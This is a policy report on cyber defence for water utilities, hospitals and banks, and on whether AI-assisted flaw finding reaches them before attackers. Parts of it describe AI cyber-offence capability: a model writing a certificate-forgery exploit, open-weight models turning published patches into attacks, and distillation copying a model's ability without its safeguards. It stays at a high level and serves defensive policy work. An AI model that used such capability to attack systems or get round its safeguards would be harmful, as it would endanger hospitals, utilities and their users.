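Texas is testing hands-on help for water utilities. On 31 August the White House and the state announced Project Watershed 250, which offers them assessments and help with repairs, according to Texas Cyber Command's *Texas to lead “Project Watershed 250” cybersecurity pilot*. Infosecurity Magazine's *White House Launches Pilot Program in Texas to Protect Water Infrastructure* reports that the service is free, including for rural utilities. Texas has more than 7,400 public water systems and more than 3,000 wastewater plants. One team visiting one site every working day would need about 40 years to reach them all, so the pilot will have to use many teams, choose its sites carefully or fix problems through the contractors that many towns share.

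Volunteers face the same bottleneck. DEF CON Franklin, which grew out of the DEF CON hacking conference, had attracted about 350 volunteers by August 2025 but worked with only five utilities in four states. A utility has to find time to explain its equipment and has good reason to be careful about giving strangers access to its pumps. Organisers launched another scheme, the Water Watch Center, at the 2026 conference to help utilities with few resources, according to SecurityWeek's *US Water Systems Get Cyber Boost From New Senate Bill*. The volunteers could probably reach more towns by working with rural water associations, whose travelling technicians already know the operators.

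The safeguard with the best measured result is CISA's free automated service, which scans organisations' internet addresses and sends them regular reports of weaknesses. CISA says new participants reduce their exposure by an average of 40% within a year. The scans may account for only part of that reduction, because organisations that sign up are probably keener to fix problems than those that don't. The scans also cover only the addresses a utility supplies, so they miss devices at other addresses, such as a contractor's forgotten modem.

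## Which safeguards are realistic for hospitals and financial firms?

A water utility can often disconnect a pump controller from the internet and lose little. Hospitals and banks can't disconnect as easily, because doctors, pharmacies, customers and other banks use their systems all day. They have to assume that some intruders will get in, and limit how far they can go and how long recovery takes. Banks usually have the money for this and a regulator that requires it, while many hospitals have neither.

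### What would have helped the hospitals

| Safeguard | Known attacks it would probably have stopped or limited | Main cost | Who can require it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second factor on remote access | Change Healthcare | A small fee per user, staff time | NHS England already does; US health department has proposed it |
| Separate networks for clinical devices | Part of WannaCry; possibly the French blood service | Months of network redesign | US health department has proposed it |
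| Backups that intruders cannot reach | None, but they might have shortened the Change Healthcare outage | Storage and restoration tests | US health department, in general terms |
| Rehearsed paper procedures and diversion plans | None, but they reduce the harm from any outage | Staff time | Medicare, through its emergency rules |
| Security terms in purchase contracts | None so far | Bargaining power | The hospital itself |

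Multi-factor authentication offers the most protection for its cost, provided it covers every remote login. In March 2025 Britain's data-protection regulator fined Advanced, a software supplier to the NHS, £3.07 million over a 2022 ransomware attack. The attackers had entered through a customer account without multi-factor authentication, although Advanced used it on many other systems. UnitedHealth also had a policy of using it, but the Change Healthcare login lacked it. A hospital therefore has to find all its remote logins, including those of its suppliers.

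Before staff separate clinical devices from the office network, they have to find out which connections are necessary, such as the one that carries scans to the archive, because a mistake can stop test results from arriving. Separation would also have prevented only part of the WannaCry disruption. The National Audit Office reported that the attack infected 1,220 pieces of diagnostic equipment, about 1% of the NHS total. Locked office computers and precautionary shutdowns caused more of the disruption.

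Backups fail if intruders can reach them. UnitedHealth's chief executive told Congress that the attack on Change Healthcare had also locked the company's backup systems. A hospital needs a copy that nobody can alter with an ordinary administrator's password, and it has to practise restoring that copy onto clean machines. Copying 500 terabytes at one gigabyte a second takes almost six days, so a hospital with a large image archive should plan to restore current prescriptions and test results before old scans.

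Until then, staff work on paper. The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, advised them in 2023 to prepare for four weeks or more without vital technology. A useful rehearsal starts with practical checks, such as whether each ward can print its patients' medication lists from a computer that works without the network. Plans to divert patients need neighbouring hospitals' agreement, because ransomware at one hospital crowds the emergency departments around it. Medicare already requires hospitals to test their emergency plans twice a year, and they can choose a cyberattack as the scenario.

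Purchasing terms work slowly because they affect only new equipment. A hospital can ask the maker to state how many years it will supply patches, how quickly it will approve them, and how its engineers will connect to the equipment. An industry council has published model contract language for these terms. A small hospital has little power to insist on them, but most American hospitals buy through purchasing groups that could.

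### What small and rural hospitals can afford

The consultancy Chartis found in 2025 that 46% of rural American hospitals were losing money on operations. Microsoft, which offers these hospitals discounted security products, estimated that year that fixing the most basic weaknesses would cost $30,000 to $40,000 per hospital. The government had earlier requested $800 million in its 2025 budget to help about 2,000 poorly resourced hospitals adopt essential safeguards, or about $400,000 each, but Congress did not fund it.

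The two estimates probably cover different work. The amount Microsoft estimates may be enough to add a second login factor and improve settings, but not to redesign a network or replace old scanners.

A federal programme is paying states $50 billion over five years, from 2026, to improve rural healthcare, and they may spend some of it on cybersecurity. If they spent 1% on cybersecurity, that would average about $48,000 a year for each of roughly 2,100 rural hospitals. This would cover the cost Microsoft estimated in the first year and leave money for monitoring afterwards. But no share is reserved for security, and a hospital close to shutting its maternity ward may need the money to keep it open.

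A rural hospital with so little money should start by securing remote logins, protecting one backup and rehearsing how to work on paper. The rehearsal matters more there than in a city, because the nearest unaffected hospital is usually much further away.

### The stalled American rule

The main American security rule for hospitals is the Security Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). It requires them to assess risks, back up patient data and plan for emergencies, but leaves many technical choices to them. In January 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) proposed specific requirements instead. Hospitals would have to use multi-factor authentication, encrypt patient data and segment their networks. They would also have to install critical patches within 15 days and be able to restore essential systems within 72 hours. HHS estimated the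 first-year cost at about $9 billion across the organisations the rule covers.

Alston & Bird's *HIPAA Security Rule* (November 2025) described the overhaul of the rule as on track for May 2026. HHS has since moved the date to July 2027, after receiving nearly 5,000 comments, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027*. It has also reclassified the overhaul from "final rule stage" to "long term actions". Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) nevertheless interprets the new date as a sign that HHS intends to finish the overhaul.

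Past HIPAA rulemaking gives some reason for both optimism and pessimism about the current security proposal. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) notes that HHS proposed one set of HIPAA changes in July 2010 and completed it in January 2013. Both steps took place under the same president, whereas the current proposal dates from the Biden administration. Another proposal, from the end of Donald Trump's first term, lay dormant throughout Biden's term and was revived in 2026. The rule that HHS completed in November 2026 is separate from the security proposal. It concerns privacy and gives patients faster access to their records (Hughes, 2026, *Updated HIPAA privacy law sets rules for sharing health data with apps*).

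Companies that make electronic record systems object to the security proposal partly because it is vague. The EHR Association's *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026) points out that hospitals would have to encrypt data according to "prevailing cryptographic standards" that HHS does not name. HHS might avoid naming a method because it could soon become unsafe, as December's news about weak cryptography shows. But hospitals need to know what counts as compliance, so HHS could publish a list of accepted methods and update it.

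The existing rule still has some force. HHS (2026) announced a settlement in June with the employee health plans of the retailer Spencer Gifts after a ransomware investigation. A 2021 law also requires HHS to consider good security practices when it sets penalties, which rewards organisations that have them. Neither the rule nor the law provides money to hospitals that cannot pay for the work.

### England and the European Union

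In 2023 NHS England told NHS organisations to use a second factor for all remote access by mid-2024, while HHS has only proposed a similar requirement. NHS England can set such rules because it funds and directs the service. It has less power over private suppliers, and the attack on Synnovis showed how much hospitals depend on them. The British bill that was before Parliament in May would let regulators supervise critical suppliers directly, in healthcare as well as energy.

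The EU's NIS2 directive gives most medium and large hospitals the same duties on backups, suppliers and incident reports as energy and water companies, but provides no money to carry them out. In January 2025 the European Commission proposed vouchers to help smaller hospitals pay for security, along with a support centre at the EU's cybersecurity agency.

### Cutting off an intruder within minutes

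Banks can let software isolate a suspicious computer or freeze an account before anyone reviews the alert. This has become more important because, according to the FBI, some AI-assisted intruders gain privileged access in under three hours. In Britain, the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury told firms in May to consider automated and AI-enabled defences that can keep pace with such attacks.

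A security system that acts automatically will sometimes act on false alarms. Suppose it wrongly isolates one machine in a thousand on a given day. At a bank with 20,000 computers, 20 employees would be cut off, but they could borrow another laptop. At a hospital with 3,600 connected medical devices, the median in the German survey, three or four devices would lose their connections, and one could be a monitor in intensive care.

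Medical devices can keep running after they are disconnected from the network, but they may lose some functions. Many infusion pumps continue to deliver the set dose, although nurses then have to enter changes by hand. A bedside monitor may still display a patient's heart rhythm but no longer send an alarm to the nurses' station. If the software isolated a monitor at night, a patient could deteriorate or go into cardiac arrest without anyone noticing. That harm could be irreversible, whereas a bank can release a wrongly frozen payment an hour later.

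Segmentation makes automatic containment safer for hospitals. Containment software can cut the link between a ward's devices and the rest of the hospital while leaving the monitors connected to the nurses' station. It can also isolate office computers freely, except those that staff need for urgent results. A clinician should decide whether to disconnect any device attached to a patient.

Some financial systems resemble hospital equipment more than office laptops. *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), from the European Systemic Risk Board, an EU body that monitors threats to the whole financial system, warns that a firm must either give attackers more time inside its systems or accept an automated response that may interrupt its services. For a clearing house that many banks depend on, the interruption could be as bad as the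 attack. The Indian payment operator accepted that kind of interruption when it cut off C-Edge.

### Limits on what thieves can take

| Safeguard | Known attacks it would probably have stopped or limited | Main cost | Who can require it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic containment | Possibly the Korean and Latin American attacks | False alarms, monitoring staff | Financial supervisors |
| Payment limits and independent sign-off | Bangladesh Bank; Binance; Arkéa | Slower payments | Financial supervisors |
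| Tests that imitate attackers | None directly, but they could have found weaknesses first | Months of specialists' time | EU and UK authorities, at selected firms |
| Swift's mandatory controls | Bangladesh Bank | Upgrades and a yearly assessment | Swift |
| Vault for customer data | None | Storage and rehearsals | Mostly voluntary in the US |
| Oversight of shared suppliers | C-Edge; possibly Arkéa | Supervisors' staff, suppliers' fees | EU and UK authorities; US agencies in part |

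Limiting total transfers per hour reduces losses even when every other defence has failed. With a limit of $50 million an hour, Binance's thieves could have taken about $200 million in their four hours instead of $6.3 billion. A large exchange has legitimate reasons to move more than that, so staff would have to plan larger transfers in advance. The limit has to run on a separate system, or intruders who control the payment system can raise it.

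Human approval has a similar weakness. In 2025 thieves altered what the approval screen showed staff at the exchange Bybit, who then approved a transfer that emptied one of its wallets. Approvers need to check the amount and the recipient through a separate channel, such as a device that computes the details itself or a call to a known number.

Bank staff cannot approve every payment. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to let customers send payments that arrive within ten seconds. Automatic checks must screen these payments, while staff review the large transfers. British banks have more time to review suspicious payments, because a 2024 change in the law lets them delay those payments for up to four business days.

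Banks' own AI tools complicate approval further, as the misuse of Binance's internal assistant showed. In November the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises America's national banks, gave its examiners a framework for evaluating banks' use of AI, including in payments. OCC (2026) lists human control among the things to check. Examiners could ask what an AI agent can do for someone using a stolen login, since an assistant that can only draft payments is far less useful to a thief than one that can send them.

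### Hiring someone to attack the bank

CBEST, which the Bank of England started in 2014, tests a bank by imitating a whole attack, whereas an ordinary security test looks for flaws in a system the bank has chosen. One company studies which criminals or states might target the bank and how they work. Another then uses those methods against the bank's live systems, while only a handful of employees know about the test. Afterwards the testers and the bank's defenders go through each step together. TIBER-EU, a European framework from 2018, works much the same way.

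DORA, the EU law behind the supplier registers, also requires such tests, normally every three years, at firms that authorities select by size and importance. The active attack must last at least 12 weeks, and the largest banks must hire outside testers. Firms that are not selected need only ordinary tests.

The Bank of England's summaries of CBEST results have repeatedly listed weak passwords, poor settings and missing patches, which real attackers also exploit, so the tests are useful. But they are infrequent. In February, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow about 200-fold between one test and the next. A bank that passed in 2025 learnt little about how it would fare against an attacker with a 2027 model. Smaller automated tests between the large ones would help, and would cost less.

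### Swift's rules and backup vaults

After the Bangladesh theft, Swift began to set security requirements for the computers its members use to send payment orders. The 2025 version had 25 mandatory controls, including a second login factor and separation of these computers from the bank's general network. Each member must confirm its compliance every year, with an independent assessment. Swift can report those that fail to their supervisors, and other members can ask to see the results before they trust a bank's messages.

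These controls cover only theft through Swift. A thief who uses another payment system, or tricks an employee into sending the payment order, avoids most of them.

Vaults protect against a different attack, in which intruders destroy a bank's record of who owns what. In Sheltered Harbor, an American industry scheme, each participating bank saves an encrypted copy of its customers' account data every night, in a common format and out of reach of its own network. If the bank cannot recover, another institution can use the copy to give customers access to their money. None of the known bank attacks destroyed account records in this way, but a vault is still worth having because customers who could not see their balances might rush to withdraw money from other banks too.

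### Suppliers that many firms share

EU supervisors can inspect the 19 critical suppliers they oversee under DORA, recommend changes and impose daily fines on those that refuse to cooperate. If a supplier ignores a recommendation, national authorities can ultimately tell banks to stop using it. That threat is hard to carry out, since a bank may need years to leave a cloud provider.

British regulators have had similar powers since January 2025 over suppliers the Treasury designates. Suppliers can also fail without a criminal attack. The FSB's *Strengthening the crisis-preparedness community in an interconnected world* describes how a failure at Google Cloud in London disrupted the payment company Revolut's app, cards, transfers and cash withdrawals, as well as services at other firms.

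The ESRB expects the supplier registers to help, but notes that they may miss suppliers further down the chain and that some firms do not have to keep one. It concludes that firms acting alone cannot manage a flaw in software they all use.

### What financial supervisors said about AI in 2026

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates financial authorities across 24 countries and jurisdictions. On 31 August its chair, Andrew Bailey, told G20 finance ministers that the effect of frontier AI (the most advanced models) on cyber risk was the most immediate concern (FSB, 2026). He asked firms to strengthen their ability to respond and recover, including with shared suppliers, and to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'*). Bailey also argued that weak defences in one country could harm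 others (Euronews, 2026, *New AI models pose growing threat to the global economy, Bailey warns*).

Supervisors agree that firms must patch faster, but worry about the consequences. A&O Shearman's *CMORG guidance on frontier AI and cyber resilience* (2026) reports guidance from a British industry group that repair times might have to shrink from weeks to days. MLex's *Global financial watchdog raises concerns over frontier AI models* (2026) reports the FSB's warning that rushed or poorly executed patches could add to the problems. The ESRB expects periods in which attackers can turn a patch into an exploit before a firm has finished testing it. In those periods a firm can only limit the damage and recover, so containment and backups deserve as much money as patching.

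In a letter dated 7 July, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026), the European Central Bank (ECB) told the heads of the large banks it supervises to submit action plans by 31 October (FMA, *ECB urges banks to draw up action plans addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*). The plans had to cover both the immediate response to models like Claude Mythos and longer-term work (Linklaters, *ECB tells EU banks to submit AI defence plans*). The ECB does not publish individual banks' plans, so outsiders cannot tell how good they are.

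Most of the other statements added no new duties. The British authorities said in May that theirs added none. *ESA statement on frontier AI models* (2026), from the EU's banking, insurance and markets supervisors, sets out possible measures under existing law. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the FCA said in September that AI was exposing weaknesses that firms already had.

American supervisors have been less prescriptive. *Bowman* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Michelle Bowman, who leads bank supervision at the Federal Reserve, wants boards to take an active part but oversight to vary with a bank's size and complexity. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that by October three American regulators were asking banks whether they used Chinese models and could control autonomous systems. It also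 quotes an unnamed European bank executive who feared major damage to banking and markets within six months, or by about April 2027.

### What other sectors can borrow

A second authentication factor, protected backups and rehearsals work in any sector and need no new law. The physical equivalent of a payment limit is a pressure valve or separate safety device, which can stop a pump from exceeding a safe level regardless of the controller's commands. Such a device would have helped at the site where Iran-linked attackers overrode the controller's own limits.

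Swift's approach is harder to copy. Banks accept its rules because they need the network, and they want other members to be secure because a forged payment order from one can cost another money. Companies connected to the main grid depend on one another in a similar way, so grid operators could set security conditions for connection. American insurers and claims processors could set similar conditions for hospitals, though a small hospital that failed to meet them would lose its income. This approach would not work for a waterworks that connects to no one else, because it has no network to be excluded from.

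Tests like CBEST suit large power companies and hospital groups, provided testers take extra care around live equipment. They would be of little use to a small town that already knows its passwords are weak. Fixed costs hold small organisations back, as the ESRB observes even of smaller financial firms, because software licences, specialists and dealings with regulators cost them nearly as much as they cost large ones.

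Direct oversight of suppliers requires legal powers that American health and water regulators mostly lack. HHS can penalise a company that mishandles patient data for a hospital, but it has no general power to inspect a supplier on the grounds that many hospitals could not operate without it. EPA has no comparable power over the contractors who connect small towns' water pumps.

Hospitals also probably have weaker incentives than banks to protect themselves against cyberattacks, because patients and neighbouring emergency departments bear much of the harm. A bank usually bears its own losses from theft, yet Adrian and colleagues still find that private incentives for managing cyber risk are too weak. Public money is therefore easier to justify for hospitals' security than for banks'.

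## Can AI-assisted defence reach these sectors in time?

A model that can find a flaw for an attacker can also find it for the software's maker. AI companies have therefore tried to give defenders a head start. They let selected organisations use a strong new model to find and fix flaws in important software, and release it widely only once they have safeguards against misuse. This works if fixes reach banks, hospitals and utilities before attackers get an equally good model. It has partly worked for large banks and software companies, but most hospitals and small utilities could not have made much use of such a short head start.

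### Who got the strongest models first

Anthropic started Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, giving about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. It also committed $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to groups that secure open-source software, according to *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026) by the policy institute IAPS. After a month the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one release of its web browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an earlier model two releases before. Fixes like these protect everyone who installs the update, including hospitals outside the project.

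Project Glasswing's first partners were mostly technology and security companies. Capacity's *Anthropic takes Project Glasswing to 15 countries* (2026) lists one bank among them, JPMorganChase. The big makers of industrial controllers appeared to be missing. Nextgov/FCW's *Operational technology providers are feeling ‘annoyance’ at exclusion from Anthropic’s Mythos rollout* (2026) quotes an unnamed person who said those choosing the partners "weren't thinking in those terms".

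In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) lists power, water and healthcare among the new industries and says many of the newcomers are vendors whose software others rely on. Anthropic did not name the newcomers, as ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure* (2026) notes, so a hospital cannot tell from the announcement whether the maker of its infusion pumps is taking part.

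| Sector | Named partners in April | Added in June | Access not publicly confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | JPMorganChase | Not mentioned as a group | Small banks and the suppliers of their core software |
| Electricity | None | Unnamed power organisations | Makers of grid equipment, small utilities |
| Water | None | Unnamed water organisations | Controller makers, small waterworks |
| Healthcare | None | Unnamed healthcare organisations | Device makers, rural hospitals |

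A small operator benefits more from its equipment manufacturer's access to AI-assisted defence than from its own. A village waterworks doesn't have its pump controller's source code and couldn't change the software if it did. If the manufacturer finds and fixes a flaw, every town that uses that controller can benefit.

President Trump's 2 June executive order told federal agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools, according to S&P Global (2026). Someone still has to act on what the tools find. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cybersecurity official, told Nextgov/FCW that companies should decide where to start before they get access, and a large bank has the staff to do that. Michelle Bowman of the Federal Reserve told Congress on 1 December that the Fed was working closely with the industry to understand how it used AI to find and patch flaws,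 according to FedScoop's *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* (2026).

### One flaw's route to an installed fix

Mythos Preview found a flaw in a cryptography library that billions of devices use to secure their connections. The model wrote an exploit that would let an attacker forge certificates, so a fake bank website could pass as the real one.

A flaw that the model finds in open-source software usually goes to a security firm or Anthropic's staff, who reproduce it and reassess its severity. They check whether a fix already exists and write a report for the maintainers, often volunteers, who look after the software. The maintainers then write a patch, which takes two weeks on average for a serious flaw. The cryptography library's maintainers had patched it by 22 May.

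Anthropic's figures are for patches that have been written, which may not yet be installed. If the library is part of a waterworks' remote-access gateway, the gateway's maker has to build the new version into its own software, test it and publish an update, and then the waterworks has to install it. The maker of a medical device also has to confirm that the device still treats patients safely. A fix can be delayed at any of these steps, and the last ones are slow in industrial equipment. In a 2024 survey of 150 organisations, cited by IAPS, only 15% patched their operational technology (OT) monthly or more often.

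Many flaws do not even get a patch. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes the company's totals for open-source software in May, and *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) examines the data again around the start of September.

| Open-source flaws, all severities | 22 May 2026 | Around the start of September 2026 |
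|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 26,153 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | About 2,545 |
| Patched, by Anthropic's dashboard | 97 | 421 |
| Patched, by Anthropic's itemised ledger | Not given | 202 |

In May Anthropic expected many more patches soon, because maintainers normally get 90 days before it publishes a flaw. By September those 90 days had passed for every flaw it had reported by 22 May. Even if all 421 patches were for those flaws, maintainers had fixed only about a quarter of them. The share may be higher, since some maintainers patch without announcing it. Several told Anthropic that they were overloaded, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly.

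The backlog is also less dangerous than its size suggests. Anthropic had withdrawn 245 of the reports by September. Among flaws rated by both the model and the maintainers, the model rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Garrity works for a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, but his count comes from Anthropic's own ledger. The security writer Bruce Schneier is more suspicious, objecting in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026) that Anthropic withholds the details outsiders would need to check its results.

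Companies can patch flaws much faster when they own the code. In three weeks, customers used one of Anthropic's publicly available models to patch more than 2,100 flaws, mostly in their own software. This helps a bank that writes its own web services, but a hospital or water utility benefits less because it runs mainly on other companies' products.

### Why more discoveries can make a slow patcher less safe

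A software flaw that nobody knows about poses little danger, but once the software's maker publishes a patch, attackers can study the patch to find the flaw, and AI makes that easier. In October, *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) showed that an open-weight model could turn published fixes for a web browser into working attacks before users had received the update.

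A rough calculation shows who gains. Let h be the chance per month that an attacker uses a hidden flaw, and p the chance per month once it is public. An operator installs the patch after T months, and would otherwise have used the equipment for another L months. If these chances are small, publishing the flaw lowers the operator's risk when

p × T < h × L.

If equipment has ten years (120 months) left to run, a bank that patches it within a month gains from publication of a flaw even if publication makes an attack 100 times as likely. A waterworks that takes a year to patch gains only if publication makes an attack less than ten times as likely. If the maker never issues a patch, the equipment stays vulnerable for all ten years, and the waterworks loses from any increase in the likelihood of attack unless the notice prompts it to isolate the equipment.

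The main argument for finding flaws anyway is that h is rising too. Attackers with a strong model can find hidden flaws themselves, and then the operator gets no warning. Mandiant reported in March 2026 that exploits were appearing an average of seven days before patches, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026). For flaws that attackers already use, publication can only help. Operators that patch slowly should also suffer only temporary losses if they catch up, because attackers can't exploit a flaw that everyone has fixed.

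A surge in patches also raises T for operators with few staff. In late October, people began talking about a "Black October" after a run of critical disclosures, and the Wall Street Journal reported that incident responders were strained. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, saw this partly as a sign that the system was working, because more people were trying to patch the internet. He also expected the rise in disclosures to take a long time to level off.

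### Gold Eagle, the government's clearing house

The White House (2026) launched Gold Eagle on 14 July to coordinate this work. The Treasury, CISA and the Department of War run it with companies that choose to take part. Participants submit flaws through a reporting platform at Carnegie Mellon University, where software checks the reports and removes duplicates. The agencies then aim to identify the most urgent flaws and get fixes to vendors and operators. The White House said Gold Eagle had already begun receiving reports, but published no figures and named no participants. In August it was not open to the public, and it was unclear who would be able to use it, according to McDonald Hopkins' *Gold Eagle Initiative* (2026).

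Katie Moussouris, who co-wrote the international standards for handling vulnerabilities, told Cybersecurity Dive that the team behind the platform had too few analysts for a programme of this size. She also warned that a central store of unpatched flaws would be a tempting target. In late November an intruder got into some systems at the Treasury's financial-crimes bureau. Those systems are separate from Gold Eagle, but the breach makes her warning more credible.

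Banks also have a legal reason to hesitate. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) reports a lawyer's warning that banks submitting flaws could expose themselves to regulators or lawsuits. A 2015 law protects companies that share some kinds of security information, but the law firm Wiley Rein noted in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) that the law was due to expire on 30 September and might not cover everything participants submit.

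Gold Eagle could be most useful to operators that cannot patch. Huff and colleagues found that manufacturers rarely publish another way to reduce the risk. A government team that wrote such advice for common pump controllers and hospital scanners would save thousands of operators from working it out alone. But it could not set their priorities. Moussouris argues in Luta Security's *Gold Eagle* (2026) that no single patching order from a central body can be right for a hospital, a bank and a federal agency.

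### Defensive AI for utilities and hospitals

The most specific published result comes from the US Energy Department, which worked with Sandia National Laboratories to develop a tool that uses language models to detect and locate attacks on the grid. The department's *CESER and Sandia National Lab are Using AI* (2026) gives the tool's accuracy as 95% and reports that it cuts the time needed to prepare grid data from two months to a few hours. The department did not explain what the 95% measures. If it means that the tool wrongly flags 5% of normal readings, a utility checking 1,000 normal readings a day would get about 50 false alarms. The researchers have yet to address invented outputs, which could hide a real attack or report a false one.

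Other programmes have published goals but no results. In December 2025 NIST announced $20 million for two AI centres run by the research non-profit MITRE, one of them for protecting critical infrastructure from cyberattacks. According to *Protecting the Systems Behind Our Everyday* (MITRE, 2026), MITRE chief executive Mark Peters has said that operational technology (OT) gets too little attention. For hospitals, the federal health research agency ARPA-H announced a programme of more than $50 million in 2024 to build software that tests patches on digital copies of medical equipment before staff install them. If the software works, it would shorten one of the slowest steps in healthcare patching.

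CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from mid-2026, judged that the strongest results in AI defence still came from pilots and controlled settings, and warned of severe vulnerability until such tools are widely used. None of these tools would have stopped the July attacks on water utilities, though AI could help find exposed controllers by checking lists of connections for any that nobody recognises.

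### How long the head start lasts

Open-weight models limit how long defenders have, because their makers cannot recall them and users can remove their safeguards. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) put them four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. In October, Lee and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) estimated six to seven months. The gap is smaller for general ability. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put it at 93 days on 3 December.

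The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. On three new test networks, it performs about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a model from June, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). If Mythos 5 was at least as capable as the Preview, Glasswing's first partners had a lead of about seven months, and the organisations added in June had at most five. Anthropic had predicted in June that other companies would catch up within 6 to 12 months.

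Seven months is long enough for a bank that patches in weeks, but short for a medical device maker that has to find a flaw, write a fix and test it before hospitals can begin to install it.

Each new generation of closed models gives defenders another lead. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have solved AISI's hardest network, which neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 finished. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, one could match the Astra models in the first half of 2027.

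### Is restricted access worth relying on?

Restricting a model delays attackers while defenders fix software that everyone uses. Governments can also use the delay to estimate roughly when the same ability will be available without safeguards. Releasing Mythos Preview to everyone in April would have given criminals and maintainers access at the same time, and criminals don't have to wait for a patch to pass testing.

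Sceptics think the restriction has achieved little. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued in June that open-weight models had already closed the gap. Later measurements show that a gap remains, but Uren was right that a restriction cannot last. It also would not have stopped the autumn attackers that Britain's NCSC described, who used cheap open models or resold access.

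Developers can also get around restrictions through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger one's outputs. Meserole (2026) told Congress in *The AI Security Landscape* that this copies much of the stronger model's ability but not its safeguards. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* (2026), US science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model to improve an earlier Kimi model. Leading American AI companies fund the body Meserole heads, and they have commercial as well as safety reasons to stop distillation.

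Restricted access is therefore useful mainly as a temporary safeguard, and its value depends on who gets access first. In 2026, technology companies, which can update their products quickly, got access first. Power, water and healthcare followed about two months later, although their equipment takes longest to fix. IAPS has proposed a separate Glasswing for operational technology (OT), in which national laboratories would work with AI developers and the makers of control equipment. If AI companies also restrict their next strong models, they could give makers of controllers and medical devices access on the first day.
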